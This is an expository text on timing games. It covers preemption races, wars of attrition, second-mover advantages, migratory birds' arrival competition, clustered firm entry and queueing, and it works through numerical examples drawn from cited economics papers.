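No firm plays an unlimited number of rounds in an instant, so a sceptic could say that Fudenberg and Tirole added the intensities only to get the result they wanted. They justified the intensities by analogy with the game "grab the dollar", but did not show that the entry game has the same limit. This omission mattered because the outcome of a discrete-time game can depend heavily on its last period.

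Steg's convergence proof closed this gap for players who use the same strategy. His formulas also show how quickly the last period stops mattering. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3 and 1, and each player would get 4.5 if nobody had moved by the end. In the last period, each player moves with probability 0.2 and expects 4.2. One period earlier, the probability is 0.29 and the expected payoff is 3.86. In the tenth period from the end, they are 0.499 and 3.006, almost exactly the values from the mixing formula.

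When the periods are very short, the ending therefore affects only the last few moments. Steg's proof also covers subgames that begin after the preemption date, in which the expected payoff approaches F as the grid becomes finer. Before the follower's entry date, the probability of entering in each of the first few periods approaches (L − F)/(L − M). This holds for any sequence of ever finer grids, including uneven ones. The extended strategies thus represent what happens when identical players can move at very short intervals.

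The defence is weaker if the firms can use different strategies. On a discrete time grid, there are also equilibria in which the firms take turns, with one ready to enter in odd periods and the other in even ones. They never enter at the same time, and whichever has the first turn can take the leader's payoff. As the grid becomes finer, the outcome may not converge, because it depends on which firm has the first turn on each grid.

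Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, objects that extended strategies determine payoffs directly from the chosen intensities, without recording who did what. Rapsch replaces the intensities with ordinary moves by giving each instant of clock time its own sequence of steps. The steps are ordered but take no time, and at each one a player either grabs the dollar or waits. As a discrete grid becomes finer, rounds that crowd together at one instant become separate steps instead of merging into a single move.

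In this framework, Rapsch rebuilt the symmetric equilibrium of grab the dollar, including a version in which the exchange rate varies and a referee's whistle releases the dollar at a random time. When the dollar is worth the same to both players, each wins it with probability one third and both grab at once with probability one third, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. The framework also lets players revise their plans between steps, which extended strategies don't allow.

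The proof covers only histories that don't depend on the opponent's private random draws. Extending it to other histories would require players to have a fresh, independent draw at every instant of continuous time, which the standard theory of random processes can't handle. According to Rapsch, earlier models have the same problem, but averaging over the random draws in advance hides it.

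## When the second to arrive does better

In the races described so far, the leader earned more than the follower at the relevant dates. Sometimes the follower earns more, which economists call a second-mover advantage. The follower can learn from the leader's mistakes, take longer to develop a better product, or avoid a cost that only one of the two has to bear. Each player would then like the other to go first, but waiting may become expensive.

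### Waiting for the leader's best date

*Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) studies two firms that develop the same new product. Each firm's version improves steadily until the firm launches it, and each firm can launch only once. The leader has the market to itself until the follower launches a better version. After that, profits depend only on the gap in quality, so the follower always waits the same length of time after the leader's launch. A later first launch only delays the follower's profits, so the follower's payoff F falls as the first launch gets later. The leader's payoff L rises at first because the leader's product improves, then falls because the improvement no longer makes up for the delay.

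The following payoffs have this shape. Dates are in years and the discount rate is 0.1:

L(t) = (20 + 10t)e^(−0.1t) and F(t) = Ke^(−0.1t).

K measures how much the follower can earn. L peaks at year 8 whatever K is and overtakes F at year (K − 20)/10.

| Year of first launch | Leader | Follower, K = 80 | Follower, K = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 59.3 | 88.9 |
| 6 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 65.9 |
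| 8 | 44.9 | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 44.1 | 29.4 | 44.1 |

When K is 80, L overtakes F at year 6, before L reaches its peak. If a firm planned to launch at year 8, its rival would launch first, so the usual race moves the first launch from year 8 to year 6, and each firm gets 43.9.

When K is 120, L overtakes F only at year 10. One firm launches at year 8 and gets 44.9, and the other follows later and gets 53.9. The follower has no reason to launch first, since a leader can get at most 44.9. The leader would rather follow, but its rival plans to wait until year 10 before launching first, and by then leading is worth only 44.1.

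Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium. It involves no rent dissipation, because the leader launches on the date it would choose if nobody could beat it to the market. They explain that a leader can earn less than the follower in equilibrium because no firm can make itself the follower without the other's cooperation, whereas the follower would preempt a leader that earned more.

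In their main example, consumers differ in how much they value quality, which favours maturation because firms that sell different qualities compete less on price. But under their formulas, maturation requires the keenest consumers to value quality about 30 times as much as the least keen, and even then the follower earns at most 3.5% more than the leader. The example also assumes that everyone buys one of the two products once both are on sale, although consumers who care so little about quality might buy neither.

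Second-mover advantages arise more readily in other models. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005), in *Innovation timing games*, compare firms that wait for cheaper production methods with firms that wait for better products. The follower does better in the first case regardless of the cost of research and development, and in the second when that cost is high.

### Which firm has to go first?

When K is 120, each firm prefers to follow, but the maturation equilibrium doesn't specify which one will. Dutta and colleagues show that a difference between the firms can determine which one follows.

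Suppose one firm, the incumbent, earns 1 a year from an old product until either firm launches the new one. Launching would end that income, so the incumbent's best date as leader moves from year 8 to year 9. If the newcomer lets year 8 pass, it gives up the 44.9 it could have earned by leading. That makes sense only if it expects the incumbent to lead at year 9, which would give the newcomer 48.8 as follower. The incumbent should infer this and launch first, at year 9, even though it has more reason to delay than the newcomer.

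This reasoning, which infers a player's plans from what it has already passed up, is called forward induction. The incumbent can't send the same signal, because it would have let year 8 pass anyway. But if the old product earned more than about 1.8 a year, the incumbent would delay so long that the newcomer would prefer to lead at year 8. The argument also requires the incumbent to treat the newcomer's delay as deliberate. If the incumbent thought the delay was a mistake, it might keep waiting.

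If one firm would earn more than the other from the new product, leading becomes better than following at an earlier date for that firm than for its rival. The rival can expect it to launch then, and by backward induction from that date, the firm with the advantage leads. If the advantage is small, the leader still earns less than the follower.

### Several peaks and unequal firms

L can have more than one peak, for instance if a better technology becomes available later. *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players* (Smirnov and Wait, 2018) gives a rule for identical firms that covers this case, provided F never rises. The first launch takes place on the earliest date at which the lower of L and F reaches its maximum. In the table above, the rule gives year 6 for K = 80 and year 8 for K = 120.

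Now suppose L reaches 40 at year 3, dips, and climbs to 60 at year 9, while F falls from 45 at year 3 to 35 at year 6, when L overtakes it. If both firms waited for the later technology, they would race to launch it first and get 35 each at year 6. One firm therefore launches the older technology at year 3 for 40 and its rival gets 45, so neither gets the 60 available at year 9.

If the firms are unequal, there may be two pure equilibria, one or none. Smirnov and Wait start from two conditions that an equilibrium must meet. The leader must earn more by leading on that date than it would have by leading on any earlier date, and its rival must earn more by following than it would have by leading earlier. Roughly, the same firm can't lead on two equilibrium dates, because it would earn more on the later one and so would wait. With two firms, there are therefore at most two equilibria.

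A date can satisfy both conditions and still fail, because they compare it only with earlier dates and the leader may prefer to wait. This can set off a chain of early moves. In the example below, firms can launch only at yearly intervals, and a coin toss decides who leads if both try at once.

| Year of first launch | Firm 1's payoff from leading | Firm 2's payoff from leading | Either firm's payoff from following |
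|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

If nobody has launched by year 5, firm 1 launches and gets 10, which leaves firm 2 with 3. In year 4, firm 1 would therefore rather wait. Firm 2 can do better than 3 by launching in year 3, when it gets 4 and firm 1 gets 6. Firm 1 foresees this, so it launches in year 1 and gets 7 instead. Smirnov and Wait call it blocking entry when a firm that expects its rival to preempt it moves even earlier, possibly with an inferior product.

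A subsidy can then delay the first launch. Suppose it raised firm 1's payoff from leading in year 4 from 8 to 11. Firm 1 would no longer wait for year 5. Firm 2 could expect 5 from following in year 4, so it wouldn't launch in year 3, and firm 1 would have no launch to block. The first launch would move from year 1 to year 4. Smirnov and Wait show that with identical firms, a higher payoff to leading can never delay the first launch.

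No pure equilibrium exists if the firms' best replies form a cycle. Suppose that on firm 2's best date for leading, firm 1 would rather lead than follow, but its payoff from leading is still rising. If firm 2 plans to launch on that date, firm 1 wants to launch just before it. Firm 2 would then rather follow, but if it holds back, firm 1 wants to wait.

Smirnov and Wait (2021) show in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage* that preemption can occur even when, at every date, both players would rather follow than lead. A player may still lead now because it expects a lower payoff from waiting.

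### Solving the war of attrition

Once L has passed its peak and F is still higher, the players are in a war of attrition. In the simplest version, each day costs each player 2, and a player gains 6 if the other concedes first:

L(t) = −2t and F(t) = 6 − 2t.

If both players use the same strategy, neither can plan to concede on a definite date, because the other would do better by waiting a moment longer. Each must therefore concede at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. Over a short time dt, waiting costs 2dt. If the rival concedes at rate λ, waiting also brings a chance λdt of gaining 6. The two are equal when

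6λ = 2, so λ = 1/3 a day.

Either player may concede first, so the contest ends at a rate of 2/3 a day and lasts 1.5 days on average. The two players together spend an average of 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, the whole value of the prize, so each has an expected net gain of 0, the same as from conceding at once. About 14% of contests last more than three days, by which time even the winner has spent more than the prize is worth. The players still continue because they can't recover what they have spent and they face the same choice between conceding and waiting as on the first day.

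A larger prize doesn't help them. If it were worth 12, each would concede at half the rate. On average, the contest would last three days and their combined spending would again equal the value of the prize. For other payoff functions, *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* gives the concession rate as the speed at which L falls, divided by F − L.

The game also has equilibria without a fight. Suppose A plans to concede whenever the contest is still going, and B plans never to concede. A concedes immediately and gets 0, while B gets 6. A can't gain by holding out because B will never concede, and B has no reason to concede because it expects A to do so immediately. The same is true at every later date, so these plans are subgame perfect. Another equilibrium reverses the roles.

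There is a continuum of equilibria between these extremes. A can concede at the start with any probability, and after that both players concede at the usual rate. If that probability is one half, B's expected payoff is 3 and A's is still 0. Only one player can have a positive probability of conceding at the start, because if both did, either would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other conceded.

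A deadline can remove the conflict. If the contest ended after one day and the players then split the prize, each would get 3 − 2 = 1 by waiting. That is better than conceding, so both would wait.

The random equilibrium is plausible when nothing distinguishes the players, but when they value the prize differently it oddly favours the one that values it less, as in grab the dollar. Suppose the prize is worth 6 to A and 12 to B. B must concede at rate 1/3 to keep A indifferent, but A need only concede at rate 1/6 to keep B indifferent, so A wins two contests out of three. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, give another reason to doubt the random equilibrium. They show that if the payoffs while fighting fluctuate randomly and the players get different payoffs from conceding, only pure equilibria remain, however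 small the fluctuations and differences are. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, find that a continuum of equilibria generally survives even when each player has private information.

In business, waiting often costs a firm profit. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, study a market where the follower pays less to enter because it can learn from the leader. The follower enters right after the leader and takes half the market. Suppose the leader would pay 100 to enter and the follower 40, the discount rate is 5%, and each would earn 8 a year. Waiting forfeits 8 a year but saves 5 in interest on the entry cost, a net loss of 3. Being second saves 60. Each firm therefore enters at a rate of 3/60, or 5% a year, and if profits stayed at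 that level, the first entry would take ten years on average.

Profits in their model fluctuate, so neither firm enters until profits are high enough. Even if the firms know in advance which of them will lead, the leader enters later than is socially efficient, because its rival will take half the market at a lower cost. When both firms enter at random, the delay is even longer.

### From attrition to preemption

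The market with K = 120 contains both kinds of conflict. From year 8 to year 10, L is falling and following pays more, so the firms are in a war of attrition. After year 10, leading pays more and both try to launch at once. Dutta and colleagues consider only pure strategies, but the firms could also choose at random. The formula for the concession rate then gives

(t − 8)/(10(10 − t)).

The rate is 0.1 a year at year 9 and grows without limit as year 10 approaches, because the gain from being second shrinks. One firm is therefore certain to launch before year 10, though possibly only just before. The chance that both are still waiting is 44% at year 9.9 and 11% a day before year 10. Each firm's expected payoff is 44.9, which is 9 less than the follower gets in the maturation equilibrium and no more than the leader gets.

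Random changes in the market make the outcome less certain. *Quick or Persistent?* describes two coffee shops that run the same franchise in one town and compete away their profits. Either can pay to switch to another franchise, which would give each shop a market of its own. The shop that stays avoids the cost of switching, so each wants the other to switch. But if the other franchise becomes profitable enough, each wants to be the one that switches.

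Steg and Thijssen (2023) develop this model in *Strategic investment with positive externalities*. As the values of the two markets fluctuate, the firms can move back and forth between attrition and a phase in which both prefer to wait, until one invests or preemption begins. Without random changes, a war of attrition always ends before preemption can start, as in the market above. With them, the firms may reach preemption before either has invested. The concession rate still grows without limit near the boundary, but the market can cross this zone so quickly that neither firm concedes. All 5,000 simulated histories passed through attrition, but 12% ended there and 88% ended in preemption.

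The prospect of preemption also affects what firms do beforehand. In the simulated example, a firm with no threat of preemption would wait until the new market was worth about 142. A firm with a rival faces the risk that both markets will lose value in a way that makes the new one relatively more attractive, and the two firms would then race to enter it while its value is low. To avoid such a race, a firm should be willing to invest before the value reaches 142, even while it would still prefer its rival to go first.

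### A reward for waiting and a penalty for being last

Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, examine a game in which waiting earns money instead of costing it, but the last to move incurs a penalty. In their main example, two shops still hold stock they bought before their supplier raised its price. Each earns a margin while it keeps its old retail price. If one shop raises its price, its customers go to the other, which earns more but may run out of stock and lose the customers' goodwill.

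Suppose each shop earns 2 a day while both keep the old price, and the last to change earns 4 a day after its rival has changed. These amounts are relative to what a shop earns once both have changed. The last shop also suffers a penalty of 12 as soon as its rival moves, and both must change by day 10. (In the original model, the penalty can grow as stock runs down.)

The shops fix their dates in advance without seeing each other's choice. No pair of definite dates is an equilibrium, because the shop with the earlier date would gain by moving closer to the later one, and if the dates were the same, either shop would gain by choosing a slightly earlier date to avoid the risk of being last.

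In the only symmetric equilibrium, each shop chooses a random date between day 5.8 and day 10. At the start of this period, waiting another day earns 2, so the probability that the rival moves that day must be about 2/12. Near the end, when the rival has almost certainly moved already, waiting earns 4 a day, so the probability must be 4/12. Each shop expects to earn 11.7, the same as if it changed its price on day 5.8 and were sure to go first.

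These plans depend on the shops committing to their dates. Once its rival has moved, a shop can no longer avoid the penalty, so it would rather keep the old price until day 10 than move on its planned date. Stańczak and Struski argue that shops may stick to their dates because changing a promotion or a maintenance booking is costly, but they acknowledge that the equilibrium may not be subgame perfect if changing plans is free.

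With free revision, the payoffs become

L(t) = 2t and F(t) = 2t + 4(10 − t) − 12 = 28 − 2t.

L overtakes F on day 7, before L peaks on day 10, so this is now a preemption game. One shop raises its price on day 7, and each gets 14, more than the 11.7 each could expect with fixed dates. In Fudenberg and Tirole's new market, by contrast, the freedom to react lowered the leader's payoff by 9 and did not raise the follower's.

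## Three or more players

With two birds and two territories, only the stronger bird has to arrive early. If a third bird threatens to take the second-best territory, the middle bird has to arrive early as well, and the leader must then arrive even earlier to stay ahead of the middle bird. Kokko calls this cascading competition.

### How the threat moves up the order

Suppose three birds have strengths 8, 4 and 2, and three territories are worth 10, 9 and 5. A bird that arrives d days early again loses d²/β, and all three birds have the same best date, t_o.

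The weakest bird would gain 4 by taking second place. It gives up when d²/2 = 4, so the middle bird has to arrive 2.83 days early, which costs it 2. The best territory is worth only 1 more than the second-best, but the middle bird has already paid for most of the journey to first place. It would let its cost rise from 2 to 3 to get there. The strongest bird therefore has to arrive on the date at which the middle bird's cost is 3:

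d²/4 = 3, so d = 3.46.

The strongest bird's cost on that date is 12/8 = 1.5. The weakest bird has no reason to go earlier, since that would cost it 6 and gain it only 5.

The table compares this outcome with two others. The top row leaves out both the third bird and its territory, and the bottom row leaves out only the territory.

| Birds and territories | Strongest bird | Middle bird | Weakest bird |
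|---|---|---|---|
| Two birds; 10 and 9 | 2 days early, nets 9.5 | On time, nets 9 | – |
| Three birds; 10, 9 and 5 | 3.46 days early, nets 8.5 | 2.83 days early, nets 7 | On time, nets 5 |
| Three birds; 10 and 9 | 4.69 days early, nets 7.25 | 4.24 days early, nets 4.5 | Nets 0 |

The weakest bird never arrives early, but its presence lowers the other two birds' combined payoff by 3 if it has a territory to fall back on, and by 6.75 if it doesn't. The strongest bird's lead over the middle bird also shrinks, from 2 days to 0.64 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. A shorter lead is enough to deter the middle bird because each extra day reduces its payoff more when the birds are already early.

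In both three-bird cases, the middle bird loses more by arriving early than the leader does, because dropping one place would lose it a lot and the leader only a little. If the territories were worth 10, 6 and 5, the large drop in value would be between first and second place. The strongest bird would then arrive 4.24 days early and lose 2.25 by doing so, and the middle bird would arrive 1.41 days early and lose 0.5.

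### The procedure for any number of birds

Kokko extends the calculation to any number of birds by working backwards from the worst territory:

1. Put every bird on the latest of the birds' best dates, and compare the worst territory with the next worst.
2. For each bird, find how much earlier it would come to get the better of the two. Its limit is the date at which the extra cost equals the difference in value.
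3. The bird that would advance least stays where it is and takes the worse territory. The others move to that bird's limit.
4. Repeat from the new date with the next territory up, until one bird is left.

In the example, the strongest, middle and weakest birds would arrive up to 5.66, 4 and 2.83 days early, respectively, to get the territory worth 9 instead of the one worth 5. The weakest bird has the lowest limit, so it stays at t_o and the others move to 2.83 days early. From there, the strongest bird would go as far as 4 days early for the best territory, and the middle bird as far as 3.46. The middle bird therefore stays at 2.83 days, and the strongest moves to 3.46.

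With this cost function, the dates follow a simple rule. If d₁ is the number of days by which the leader comes early, d₂ the number for the next bird, and so on, then

d_j² = d_{j+1}² + β_{j+1}(B_j − B_{j+1}).

For the leader, this gives 12 = 8 + 4 × 1. A drop in value anywhere in the order therefore makes every bird above it arrive earlier, and the effect is larger if the bird just below the drop is strong.

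### A hundred territories

Kokko also simulated a population competing for 100 territories whose values averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty for arriving early was again e^(kd) − 1, where k averaged 0.5 and varied only slightly between birds.

With 100 birds, every bird got a territory. All of them arrived within four units of t_o, and their net gains ranged from about 8 to 10. When Kokko added 30 birds without adding territories, all 100 breeders arrived more than four units early and almost at the same time. Their net gains ranged from about 0 to 5, so the race used up at least half the total value of the territories.

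A rough calculation shows where the four units come from. The worst of 100 such territories is worth about 7.5. The best floater (a bird left without a territory) would gain all of that by displacing the last breeder. The last breeder has to arrive about four units early to deter it. Because the breeder is barely stronger than the floater, it loses almost as much by arriving this early as it gains from the territory. The breeders above it compete over much smaller differences in value, so arriving slightly earlier still is enough to keep them in order.

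The floaters cause this loss but bear none of it. Floaters that know their rank arrive at t_o or don't migrate. The weakest breeders lose the most, whereas the best birds do when arrivals are spread out.

Kokko predicts that when the population is large and the number of territories hasn't changed, birds will arrive earlier in the year and closer together in time. This requires birds to know how many local rivals they will face at their destination, which is difficult for long-distance migrants. Kokko also predicts that if birds can spend the winter on the breeding grounds and competition makes arrival dates early enough, the best birds may do better by never leaving, and only the weaker ones will migrate.

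### When a weaker bird overtakes a stronger one

The strongest bird comes first in these examples because advancing by another day always harms it less than it harms the others. The order depends on the added harm from advancing beyond the date that competition has already forced, so a lower total harm isn't enough.

Suppose the strongest bird loses 0.5 for each of the first four days it arrives early and 1.5 for each additional day. The middle bird loses 1 for each day it arrives early, and the weakest loses 2. The strongest bird's total loss is the lowest for any arrival less than eight days early. The territories are worth 20, 19 and 9.

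Without the weakest bird and its territory, the strongest bird comes one day early and takes the best site. With them, whichever bird takes second place must come five days early to deter the weakest. By then, the strongest bird has reached the range where each extra day harms it more. It would come only another two-thirds of a day earlier to gain 1, while the middle bird would come a full day earlier. The middle bird therefore comes first, 5.67 days early. The strongest comes second, five days early, because it would lose its place to the weakest bird if it came any later.

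The strongest bird still does best overall, netting 15.5 compared with 14.33 for the middle bird and 9 for the weakest. Kokko explains why this holds generally. If a weaker bird ended up with more, a stronger one could copy its arrival date and get the same territory while losing less by arriving then.

In Kokko's simulation with penalties of this kind, 100 birds arrived in order of quality because competition never pushed arrival early enough for the better birds to lose their advantage. Adding 30 floaters did push arrival that early, and some weaker birds arrived before stronger ones. The reversals were slight because the breeders arrived almost together. A small departure from the expected order in the field would therefore be weak evidence about whether condition determines arrival.

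### Three firms that can react to one another

Preemption leaves two identical firms with equal payoffs but, as Fudenberg and Tirole found, this need not hold for more than two.

When a rival's entry lowers the profit of the firms still outside the market, two remaining firms may either race to enter or wait and enter together, as in the contested market. Suppose they would wait if the first entry came on the planned date but race if it came earlier. A firm that preempted the leader would then trigger the race and shorten its own time alone in the market. The prospect of that race can deter the other firms from preempting the leader, even though the leader earns more than they do.

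*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) excludes this possibility by assuming that a firm's profit before entry doesn't depend on how many rivals have entered. It also assumes that entry is at first too expensive even for a permanent monopolist, since otherwise some firms might enter at date 0 and keep a higher payoff than the rest. If several firms try to enter at the same instant, a random draw picks one. The others see the result and can still enter at that instant or wait, so firms never enter together by accident.

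Under these assumptions, the game has only one outcome in pure strategies, apart from which firm takes which place. All the firms get the same payoff, however many there are.

The new market from the two-firm case illustrates the solution. The cost of entry, valued at date 0, is still 100e^(−0.2t), and a firm earns 10 a year alone and 4 a year with one rival. Suppose a third firm can also enter, after which each earns 2 a year. The last firm enters on its best date, 23.03, and gets a payoff of 1. First and second place must then each be worth 1 too. The race for second place moves the second entry to 12.04, and the race for first place puts the first entry at 3.57. In the table, a fourth firm reduces yearly profits to 1 each once it enters.

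| Number of firms | Entry dates | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.93 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.23 and 16.09 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.57, 12.04 and 23.03 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.88, 13.86, 18.97 and 29.96 | 0.25 |

Adding a third firm delays the first entry. Competition for second place shortens the leader's time alone from almost 14 years to about eight and a half, so leading is worth less. Adding a fourth firm weakens the competition for second place, which makes leading more attractive again.

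*Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2006) found the same alternation when demand fluctuates randomly and firms enter once demand reaches a threshold. In its example, the first firm enters at a demand level of 2.21 if it has no rivals, 1.40 if there are two firms, 1.51 with three, 1.47 with four and 1.49 with five. A government that wanted the first firm to enter early would prefer an even number of potential entrants, though the difference soon becomes negligible as the number grows.

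### Why several firms enter together

The first two firms can enter on the same date. The next table varies only the yearly profit each firm earns when two are in the market. The third firm always enters at 23.03, and every firm still gets 1.

| Yearly profit with two firms in | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.57 | 12.04 |
| 5 | 5.11 | 9.16 |
| 6 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| 7 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
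| 8 | 3.57 | 3.57 |

As second place becomes more valuable, players compete harder for it, so the second entry happens earlier. This leaves the leader less time alone, so the first entry happens later, until the two entries coincide. Bouis and colleagues call these opposite movements the accordion effect.

If the profit is 7, a firm could try to enter alone just before 5.11, when its rivals plan to enter. Valued at date 0, it would earn at a rate of 6 a year while alone, but the cost of entry is still falling by 7.2 a year. Entering sooner would lose money even without a rival in the market, so no firm preempts the joint entry. If the profit is 4, a firm that enters just before the second entry at 12.04 earns at a rate of 3 a year and pays only 1.8 more per year of earlier entry, so the firms race to be first.

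The firms can't put off the joint entry either. If they all waited until 6.93, the date a monopolist would choose, the first two to enter would get 5 each and the last would get 1. A firm with a two-in-three chance of being among the first two would expect 3.67, but it could get almost 5 for certain by entering a day earlier. Its rivals could do the same, so the entry date moves earlier until being among the first two is worth no more than being last.

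The general test compares the date of the next entry, already known from working backwards, with the date a firm would choose if it could earn the current place's profit forever. If the next entry comes on or before that date, the two entries happen together. Otherwise, the firms race for the current place until its payoff equals that of the next.

Entries therefore cluster when successive entrants earn similar profits. In this example, clustering requires the profit with two firms to be at least halfway between the profits with one and with three. Bouis and colleagues show that greater uncertainty about demand widens the range in which the first two enter together. But with profits proportional to 10 with one firm and 2 with three, the first two never enter together if the figure for two firms is below about 4.97, however uncertain demand is.

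Larger clusters are possible too. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler give an example with five firms, in which yearly profits are 340 with one firm in the market, 320 with two, 280 with four and 270 with five. If the profit with three is 300, all five enter separately. If it is 308, the second and third enter together, and if it is 316, the first three enter together.

Joint entry can also change the effect of an extra competitor. When two firms in the market earn 8 each, the first entry comes at 5.11 if there are only two potential entrants. A third potential entrant brings it forward to 3.57.

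Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that firms can adopt a technology simultaneously even when each loses profit whenever a rival enters. Simultaneous adoption therefore does not require firms to learn from one another or benefit from using the same technology, the explanations economists often give. Someone who knows the costs and observes the entry dates can also draw conclusions about profits. From entries at 5.11, 5.11 and 23.03, for example, one could infer profits of 2 with three firms and 7 with two. A single firm's profit would have to lie between 7 and 12, because a more valuable monopoly would have led one firm to enter earlier.

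### Why birds bunch and firms coincide

Birds and firms both bunch above a large drop in value. In the bird example, the territories fall in value by 1 and then by 4. In the market with a profit of 7, yearly profits fall by 3 and then by 5. Each drop makes players compete hard to avoid last place. (Rushes in very large crowds can have other causes.)

The two games differ in the value of being first. The first bird gains 1 over the second even if it arrives only a minute earlier, so it always needs some lead to deter its rival. A firm gains from being first only while it is alone. If it enters a day before the others, it earns one day of monopoly profit, which may not cover the extra cost. Firms can therefore enter on the same date, whereas the birds' arrival dates draw close but always differ.

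This difference also explains why a new competitor can make the first arrival either earlier or later. Suppose a third firm joins the original two-firm market but would earn nothing by entering last. Like a floater, it makes the others compete for the last worthwhile place. The second entry moves earlier, from 16.09 to 9.16, and its payoff falls from 4 to 0. But the first entry moves later, from 2.23 to 5.11, because the leader can expect only four years alone. A floater makes the first bird arrive earlier because the difference between the two best territories doesn't shrink when the second bird arrives sooner.

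### Does the most efficient firm enter first?

If two firms differ only in their profits after entry, the more efficient one always enters first. It earns more as the leader, and its less profitable rival has less reason to race. *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) shows that adding a third firm can reverse this order.

Consider one efficient firm and two identical inefficient ones, with the same entry costs as before. Their yearly profits are as follows.

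| Firms in the market | Efficient firm | Inefficient firm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 9.5 |
| Two | 6 | 5 against the efficient firm, 5.5 against the other |
| Three | 4 | 1 |

If the efficient firm enters first, the other two race to avoid being last, and one of them enters at 7.99. The efficient firm's best date as leader is 6.93, so it would be alone for only about a year and would get 6 in total.

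If an inefficient firm enters first, the efficient firm has only one weak rival left. That rival would gain nothing by preempting it, so the efficient firm can wait until 12.04, its best date for entering second. It then gets 8, more than it could get by leading.

The inefficient firm that enters first can therefore expect a long monopoly. The two inefficient firms race to be first until one enters at 3.07, almost nine years before the efficient firm. The other waits until 29.96, and each gets 0.25. The leader's yearly profit as a monopolist is slightly lower than the efficient firm's would be, but its monopoly lasts much longer.

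Adding a weak competitor puts a weaker player in front, as it does with the birds, but for a different reason. The weaker bird leads because an extra day harms it less, while the weaker firm leads because the race that follows its entry is less intense.

How often this happens depends on the market. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler calculated the outcome for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. In one case where the entry cost falls by about 5% a year, an inefficient firm enters first if its production costs are between 3.9% and 7.8% above the efficient firm's. With a different demand curve, the range is only 1.5% to 1.65%, and they found no such range when the entry cost fell by about 2% a year, the slowest rate they tried. If all three firms differ in efficiency, the least efficient can't enter first, because the middle firm would earn a higher monopoly profit and keep its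 monopoly longer.

The reversed order tends to hurt customers, who face a monopolist with higher costs and wait longer for a second supplier. The delay saves some entry costs, but in the numerical examples the loss to customers is usually larger. The result is also a problem for empirical studies that assume firms enter in order of profitability. If the firms were racing, those already in the market may not be the most efficient of the potential entrants.

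## Arrivals chosen without seeing the others

A firm that sees its rival enter can drop its own plan and avoid the expense of racing. Players who choose their arrival dates without seeing the others' choices can't do this, because by the time they learn that someone came earlier, they have already spent what it took to arrive early themselves.

Suppose two players want one prize worth 10, which goes to whoever arrives first. Each hour of earliness reduces a player's payoff by 2, win or lose. No pair of fixed arrival times is an equilibrium. If one player always came three hours early, the other would come a few minutes before that and win. If one always came five hours early, the other would gain nothing by competing and would come on time, so the first would have no reason to come so early.

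In the symmetric equilibrium, each player picks its arrival time at random, with every moment from zero to five hours early equally likely. A player that comes x hours early beats its rival with probability x/5, so it wins 10 × x/5 = 2x on average, which equals what it loses by coming early. Its average net gain is therefore 0 for any arrival time in that range.

On average, each player arrives 2.5 hours early and pays 5, so together they pay 10, the full value of the prize. In any single race, the total is as likely to be above 10 as below it. On average, the winner arrives 3.3 hours early and has a net gain of 3.3, while the loser has a net loss of 3.3.

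If one player could announce its arrival time, it would have to arrive five hours early to make the other give up. Arriving that early would use up the full value of the prize, 10, while the rival would lose nothing. The total loss is the same when the players choose without seeing each other's times, but they share it.

The same was true of the unequal birds in Kokko's game, but when neither player sees the other's choice, the weaker one sometimes wins. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each hour of earliness costs A 1 and B 2. A then picks its arrival time at random, evenly between zero and five hours early. B arrives on time half the time and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way. Each has an average cost of 2.5. A nets 5 and B nets 0, as they would if A announced its arrival time in advance, but B now wins a quarter of the time.

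Extra players don't raise the total either. With three identical players, each pays 3.3 on average. Each player arrives early less often, because a moderate lead is now less likely to win. The first arrival is on average 3 hours early instead of 3.3 hours.

### A queue that serves everyone

The loser of such a race gets nothing, but a late arrival loses only time when the resource serves everyone in turn. The economist William Vickrey studied this case in 1969 with a model of the morning commute, in which drivers want to reach work at a set time but must all pass through a bottleneck. Each driver weighs time spent in traffic against getting to work too early or too late.

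*The Concert Queueing Game* (Juneja and Shimkin, 2012) analyses a queue at a counter that opens at a known time, such as a concert box office. People may line up before it opens. Each person loses α per hour in the queue and β per hour between the opening and the start of their service.

The solution is simplest for a large crowd. Suppose 100 people want tickets, the counter serves 100 an hour, α is 2 and β is 1. In equilibrium, people arrive at a steady rate of about 67 an hour, from half an hour before opening until an hour after it.

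| Arrival | Time in the queue | Start of service | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes before opening | 30 minutes | At opening | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| At opening | 20 minutes | 20 minutes after opening | 0.67 + 0.33 = 1 |
| 30 minutes after opening | 10 minutes | 40 minutes after opening | 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 |
| 60 minutes after opening | None | 60 minutes after opening | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The arrival rate must leave people indifferent between arrival times. If nobody else arrived in the meantime, a person who came an hour later would spend an hour less in the queue, a gain of 2. But each person who arrives during that hour adds a hundredth of an hour to both the wait and the lateness, a loss of 0.03. The gain and the losses cancel if about 67 people arrive in that hour.

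If each person arrived exactly when their turn was due, nobody would queue and the average cost would be 0.5. Competition for early places therefore doubles the average cost, and in a large crowd it does so whatever the values of α and β.

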